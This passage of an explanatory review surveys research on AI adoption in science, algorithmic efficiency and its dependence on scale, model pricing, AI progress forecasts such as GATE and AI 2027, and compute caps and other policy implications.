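A small model may also be the right tool. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, gives two examples from molecular biology. MSAPairformer, a protein model with 111 million parameters, beat the previous leading methods on a standard benchmark, and GPN-Star, a genomics model with 200 million parameters, outperformed one with 40 billion. A biologist who chose either would widen the gap in size without losing performance.

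Citations are a doubtful measure of benefit here, since papers that use AI of any kind tend to attract more of them. Gao and Wang (2023), in *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research*, found this citation premium among 74.6 million publications up to 2019, but describe their analyses as correlational. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, found that AI papers in the natural sciences receive 98.7% more citations a year than other papers and cover a narrower range of topics. Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, call the premium "unwarranted" and report substantially higher retraction rates for AI-based work, though not in computer science and some neighbouring fields. Some of the extra citations to papers with large models could also reflect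 a fashion for AI.

Trišović and colleagues suggest that scientists stay with small models partly because of cost. That is plausible, and cost is the usual argument for giving researchers public computing resources, but the study did not measure what anyone paid or could afford. Much the same pattern would appear if scientists chose small models out of habit, because they wanted a reproducible method, or because small models suited the task.

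### Use that leaves no citation

The method can only find models that authors cite. Scientists who ask a chatbot to write code or polish a paragraph often don't cite it, and this uncited use probably skews towards large closed models. Both the 78% share for open-weight models and the gap in size may therefore be overestimates. The sample also favours English-language and open-access papers.

The amount of uncited use is very large, at least in writing. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, examined 1.19 million open-access biomedical papers for 379 words that large language models (LLMs) favour, such as "delves" and "potential". They projected each word's frequency from 2018–2022 forward to estimate how common it would have been without LLMs. If *q* is the share of texts that contain a word and *p* is the projected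 share, the share of texts written with some help from an LLM must be at least:

(q − p) / (1 − p)

In December 2025, the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, against a projected 33%, which implies that at least 25% of abstracts had LLM help. Tracking many words together gives tighter bounds. By this method, 52% of full papers showed signs of LLM help in 2024, and 89% did in December 2025. Trišović and colleagues' adoption rates for 2024 are 1.0% in medicine and 1.7% in biology.

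The two results are compatible because they measure different activities. An author who corrects the grammar of one section with a chatbot counts in the first but not the second. Holzwarth and colleagues also found the least LLM help in methods sections. They detected it in 32% of methods passages from December 2025, compared with 68% of discussion passages of the same length.

Holzwarth and colleagues also cite a survey by the publisher Wiley, in which over 70% of respondents in mid-2025 said they used LLMs for help with writing. The researchers suspect that people underreport their use.

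### Other counts of AI in science

Studies that count AI as a research method mostly find shares higher than 1.5%, because they include older and simpler kinds of machine learning. Trišović's Sloan Foundation grant also covers these kinds. Hajkowicz, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence adoption in the physical sciences, natural sciences, life sciences*, searched 137 million publications for 214 AI phrases and found a share of 5.3% by 2021. Phrase searches also pick up papers that only discuss AI.

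Castro-Torres and colleagues tried to exclude such papers by having a language model extract the methods from abstracts. They also compared abstracts with full texts for about 348,000 articles from the journal *PLOS ONE*, and found AI methods in 7.6% of the articles using the full text and 2.1% using only the abstract. They did not check the full-text results for false positives, and they think the journal's quantitative leaning pushes the figure up. Still, the difference supports Trišović and colleagues' decision to work from the body of each paper.

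| Study | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trišović and colleagues | use or customization of a cited foundation model | 1.5% of publications, 2024 |
| Castro-Torres and colleagues | any AI method named in the abstract | 2.8% (social sciences and humanities) to 10.7% (physical sciences and engineering) of works that report methods, 2024 |
| Hajkowicz and colleagues | AI phrases | 5.3% of publications, 2021 |
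| Stanford HAI | AI-related papers in the natural sciences | 6.8% of publications, 2025 |
| Hao and colleagues | AI-augmented papers in six natural sciences | 0.75% of publications, 1980–2025 combined |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | signs of LLM help in biomedical writing | 52% of papers, 2024 |

Trišović and colleagues use the 0.75% figure from Hao and colleagues as a low estimate of current adoption. The figure is an average over 45 years, most of them before deep learning, so the rate for 2025 must be considerably higher.

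### Since 2024

Trišović and colleagues' data end in 2024, and their list of models dates from September of that year. AI use in research has risen quickly since then. Stanford HAI counts about 80,150 AI-related papers in the natural sciences in 2025, 26% more than the year before. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) puts the share of papers with traces of an LLM at 20% in 2024, 54% in 2025 and 87% in the first half of 2026. The 2025 figure could be as high as 80% under other assumptions about how astronomers' vocabulary would have changed without LLMs.

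Such estimates may become less reliable as word use changes. Thelwall (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, tracked 80 such terms in 1.25 million articles from the publisher MDPI. Their use rose across the sciences until 2024, but in 2025 some declined while others kept rising. Authors may be avoiding words that readers now associate with chatbots, or newer models may write differently.

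Wide use of AI in writing has so far had a limited effect on the published literature. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the vocabulary, structure, reasoning and author teams of 2.5 million full papers in five disciplines from 2015 to 2025. Apart from the frequency of some words, most trends from before 2023 continued. MIT FutureTech likewise describes AI methods in science as having grown near-exponentially for more than a decade, with no sudden transition.

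## What does the work imply for AI's costs, forecasts and policy?

The algorithms paper implies that developers with more compute gain more from the same ideas. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOPs, a decade of better algorithms may have brought a gain of only about 20x, less than the 32x they expect from Moore's law over ten years. They put the gain for developers of the largest models in the "tens of thousands", but that fits the total in their earlier version better than the current 3,360x.

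The advantage looks different in terms of loss. The fitted curves for the LSTM and the Transformer give the following values, though the second row is a long extrapolation:

| Training budget | Extra compute an LSTM needs to match a Transformer | Adjusted loss, LSTM | Adjusted loss, Transformer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ FLOPs | about 37x | 2.88 | 2.26 | 0.62 |
| 10²² FLOPs | about 3,200x | 1.33 | 0.78 | 0.56 |

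The small developer's loss falls by slightly more in absolute terms, although the large developer saves far more compute. The large developer's loss falls by a greater percentage, 42% compared with 22%. Whether the absolute or the percentage drop matters more depends on how a drop in loss translates into useful ability.

### Do cheap models catch up?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. Trišović is not an author of that paper. It compares a "meek" developer, who always spends $1,000 on a training run, with a rival whose spending starts at $1,000 and grows 3.57-fold a year. Both benefit from cheaper hardware (1.4x a year) and better algorithms (2.8x a year, the estimate by Ho and colleagues), and both follow the Chinchilla scaling law. If $1,000 buys 10²⁰ FLOPs at the start, the gap in loss after *t*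 years is:

gap ≈ 0.85 × (3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

The figure of 3.92 combines the yearly gains from hardware and algorithms, and the figure of 14 also includes the rival's growing budget. The gap in loss between the two models peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years. By year ten the rival spends roughly $340 million on a training run, but its lead has shrunk to 0.09 because both models are approaching the same irreducible loss.

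The algorithms paper compares each developer with what it could have done using older methods, while *Meek Models* compares two developers with each other, so both conclusions can hold. The papers do conflict on whether a $1,000 run gains as much from new algorithms as the largest run does. If, in the extreme case, the meek developer gains nothing from new algorithms, the gap peaks at about 0.55 in the sixth year, is still 0.49 in the tenth, and takes more than 40 years to shrink to 0.09. Cheap models still catch up in the formula, but too slowly to matter for most plans.

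People who only want to run a model should catch up faster. Under Chinchilla scaling, training compute grows with the square of a model's size, so someone who can afford to run a model ten times larger gets the benefit of about 100 times more training compute. There is some support for this in prices, since the best MMLU-Pro score among models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens has moved closer to the best score overall. When Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson grouped models by parameter count instead, the gap seemed constant or growing.

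Their argument also assumes that models learn from a fixed body of human text. They are unsure whether it applies to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, or to competitive settings, where a small edge can decide who wins. Developers now do much of their work in these two areas.

### Do the leaders have a "secret sauce"?

A leading company could also stay ahead by keeping its best methods secret. Mertens and colleagues, again without Trišović, looked for such an advantage in their data on 809 models. They related each model's MMLU-Pro score, converted to log-odds, to the logarithm of its training compute, with separate terms for the release period and the developer. They attributed the remaining variation to the individual model. They then expressed each effect as a multiple of compute. Shared progress added 0.692 to the log-odds and tenfold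 more compute added 0.789, so shared progress had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute and conclude that no company or country is likely to keep a lead without it. Between Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and GPT-4.5, the best of the last, training compute grew about 5,000-fold and the log-odds rose by 2.5. Extra compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and company-specific methods 0.3, while model-specific factors subtracted 1.3.

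Company-specific methods matter more among small models. Microsoft's models used compute about 60 times more efficiently than small developers' models, and DeepSeek's used it 2.3 times more efficiently. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too imprecise to show any advantage over small developers. Even within a single company, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times more efficiently than one at the 10th.

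Among major developers, the compute needed for a score of 15% fell 50-fold. The comparison ends with Nvidia's Minitron 4B, made by cutting down a larger model and training the result to imitate the original. The compute figure appears to omit the larger model's training, so some of the saving depends on an earlier, compute-intensive run.

The study excludes reasoning models, and its compute figures for many closed models are guesses by outsiders, although dropping those models did not change the main finding. If newer methods helped mainly at large scale, extra compute should have become more useful over time. Mertens and colleagues found no significant change, but this is weak evidence against scale dependence because their data begin in late 2022, long after the switch to Transformers.

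### The price of running a model

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch, Mertens and Thompson (2025) studied what users pay. This is not Trišović's work either. They recovered price lists for April 2024 to November 2025 from the Internet Archive and combined them with Epoch AI's records of how many tokens each model used on a benchmark. They calculated the price of running the whole benchmark because a reasoning model can be cheap per token but expensive to use. Their main estimates cover models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

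| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price for a given score | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 5.3x | 2.4x–11.5x |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7x | 5.3x–25.9x |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 4.7x | 0.7x–32x |

To isolate algorithmic progress, the team studied open-weight models. Any company can host these, so competition should keep profit margins thin. The price of reaching a given GPQA score with these models fell 4.6x a year, or 3.2x after removing the effect of yearly hardware improvements. This estimate depends on which models are included. Across all open-weight models, including those that others had already beaten, prices fell only 1.2x a year, less than cheaper hardware alone would explain. The rate also varies by GPQA score, from 1.7x a year for the lowest scores to 31x for the highest.

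Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, as models grew larger and generated longer reasoning. About half of the measured progress on GPQA was associated with higher spending. Users who always want the best model therefore pay more each year, even though matching the previous year's level of ability costs much less. Gundlach and colleagues warn that if this continues, access to the best models may narrow to users with large budgets.

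### Forecasts that treat algorithms as extra compute

Many forecasts of AI's future convert better algorithms into an equivalent amount of compute. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces the method to a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated the compute needed to reach human-level AI and added expected algorithmic progress to get "effective compute". Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, uses the same idea:

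effective compute = physical compute × software efficiency

In GATE, software efficiency is a multiplier that starts at 1 and grows with research spending, up to a ceiling. As effective compute for training rises, AI can do a larger share of the economy's tasks. GATE's introduction acknowledges that a single multiplier doesn't capture how efficiency improvements vary with scale.

That omission matters most in scenarios where compute stops growing. According to the fitted curves, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows about 2.4x with every tenfold increase in compute. A forecaster who wrongly attributes this growth to research will expect it to continue after the supply of chips levels off. GATE also measures efficiency against the algorithms in use when a simulation begins, which are already Transformers. Their growing lead over LSTMs should therefore not count towards future gains,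 which have to come from new methods.

AI 2027 is a widely read scenario of very rapid progress. In *Takeoff Forecast*, one of its supporting documents, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assume, by contrast, no increase in training compute after AI becomes a superhuman coder. They estimate a 15% chance that human researchers alone would need no additional time to get from there to a superhuman AI researcher, and otherwise a median of 4 years. They then assume that AI speeds up the research 5-fold at the first milestone and 25-fold at the second, which cuts the median time to about 0.3 years.

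Gundlach and colleagues criticize both AI 2027 and GATE for assuming smooth exponential gains at any level of compute. The criticism fits GATE better than this part of AI 2027, which holds compute fixed and uses the forecasters' judgement that progress would take 4 years. That estimate could still be too optimistic because it draws on a decade in which training runs grew enormously. But doubling it would only roughly double the 0.3, so the assumed speed-ups from AI matter much more. The forecasters replaced this model in December 2025.

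A more recent forecast, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), uses FutureTech's numbers directly. Its baseline for efficiency gives half the weight to the 3.2x yearly gain from the price study and a sixth to each of three other measures. The baseline is therefore affected by that figure's wide interval, 1.5x to 6.8x, and by its sensitivity to the choice of models.

J. Tillman's essay for Forethought considers how scale dependence affects the chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms very quickly without more compute. The simpler argument makes such an explosion less likely. Using totals from the earlier version of the algorithms paper, Tillman calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew historically, but only every 13 months for runs held at 10¹⁸ FLOPs. Almost all of that slower progress came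 from the Transformer.

The argument for higher odds is that each increase in compute may make a new set of algorithms useful. Past progress would then be a poor guide to the gains from the next set, which could be much larger. An explosion that began after training runs had reached 10³² FLOPs might produce methods that are useless at 10²⁷.

Measurements support the first argument. The second rests mainly on uncertainty about larger scales and requires a large increase in compute before the explosion starts. If compute stayed at today's level, scale dependence would mostly lower the odds of an explosion. Tillman adds that reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too, but nobody has measured its gains as cleanly as those in pretraining.

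### Limits on compute

Some proposals to slow the development of dangerous AI would cap the size of training runs. Better algorithms weaken a cap because developers can do more with the permitted compute. Tillman discusses a proposed treaty that would set the limit at 10²⁴ FLOPs. The treaty assumes that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run at the limit in ten years would match a run using 59,000 times as much compute today, which is why the treaty would also restrict research on algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency doubled every 13 months instead, the factor would be about 600, and there would be less need to restrict research.

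The opposite policy, letting compute grow while holding back algorithms, looks harder because large training runs make good ideas easier to spot. Tillman's example of such a policy is AI 2040, a plan in which training runs grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOPs by 2035 while algorithmic progress slows. Even at current compute budgets, for example, if nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, a badly built one would beat an LSTM so clearly that someone would soon notice.

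Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, are more doubtful about controls on hardware. They divide innovations into compute-dependent ones, which help only with large amounts of compute, and compute-independent ones, which help at any scale. They argue that compute-independent innovations would keep models improving even if compute stopped growing. They tested several innovations of both kinds on small language models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. In the smaller model, three compute-independent innovations together improved training efficiency by 3.5x. Two compute-dependent innovations made training less efficient in the smaller model and had little effect in the larger one.

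In their own results, the combined gain from the three supposedly independent innovations fell by half, to 1.8x, when the model roughly doubled in size. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but a gain that changes this much is hardly independent of scale. Nearly all developers also use these or similar methods already, so they could not gain from them again under a future cap.

Sanderson and colleagues also point to DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company trained under US export controls. Training took 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse, took 31 million on better chips. Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities* makes the same comparison and adds that DeepSeek's most effective innovations worked best at scale. By the usual rule of thumb, training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, which would have exceeded the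 treaty's cap. The case shows that a developer can do well with fewer and weaker chips, but it doesn't show what a developer could do with very little compute.

The disagreement is narrower than it first appears, because Sanderson and colleagues accept that the biggest gains need compute and that controls would slow progress, and Gundlach and colleagues do not say that controls would stop it. The important question for policy is how fast methods improve at a fixed budget near a realistic cap. Researchers could test this by training the best recipe of each recent year with equal compute, including the training that follows pretraining, and repeating the comparison at several budgets up to perhaps 10²³ FLOPs. Steady gains at every budget would support Sanderson and colleagues, while gains only at the larger budgets would support a cap.

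The closest evidence is the gain of 1.57x a year that Patel and Han found in much smaller runs. At that rate, after ten years a run at the cap would match one that used about 90 times as much compute at the start. A cap would last longer than assumed in the treaty, but it would still need tightening.

*Meek Models* raises a separate problem for regulators. US rules have singled out models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOPs, and EU rules those trained with more than 10²⁵. If cheap models eventually approach the frontier, such thresholds give governments only a "governance window" in which a few organizations have the most capable systems and can learn to handle them safely. Scale dependence would lengthen this window, but once it closed, dangerous abilities could spread to people whose training runs are too small for any threshold to cover.

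These are arguments about what governments should do, but evidence that governments have acted on the two papers is lacking. The US House of Representatives' bipartisan task force on AI published its report in December 2024, before either paper appeared, so any FutureTech research in it must be other work.

### Public computing and open models for science

Trišović's own research bears most directly on science policy. She found that scientists use much smaller models than developers build, but the average gap is too small to require public supercomputers. Computer scientists' papers since 2023 used models averaging 305 million parameters. A model 6.9 times larger has about 2 billion parameters and takes up about 4 gigabytes, which fits on a good laptop. Training and technical help might benefit many researchers more than extra hardware.

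The case for public computing is stronger for scientists who want to retrain large models or test the newest ones. *The Price of Progress* reports that running SWE-bench Verified on some models costs thousands of dollars, a serious obstacle for a small academic group that needs to compare many models. A funder could test how much cost matters by giving computing credits to randomly chosen applicants and comparing their choice of models, and later their results, with those of the other applicants.

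The evidence on open-weight models is firmer. They make up 78% of the adoptions that Trišović and colleagues found. The true share may be lower because some chatbot use goes uncited, but rules that stopped developers from releasing open models would still disrupt a good deal of scientific work. According to the price study, open models offered the best value at low and medium prices in November 2025, while closed models had the highest scores. But most of the open models that scientists adopt are small and several years old, so a rule that covered only the largest new releases would affect few of the uses in Trišović's data, though it could limit what scientists adopt later.
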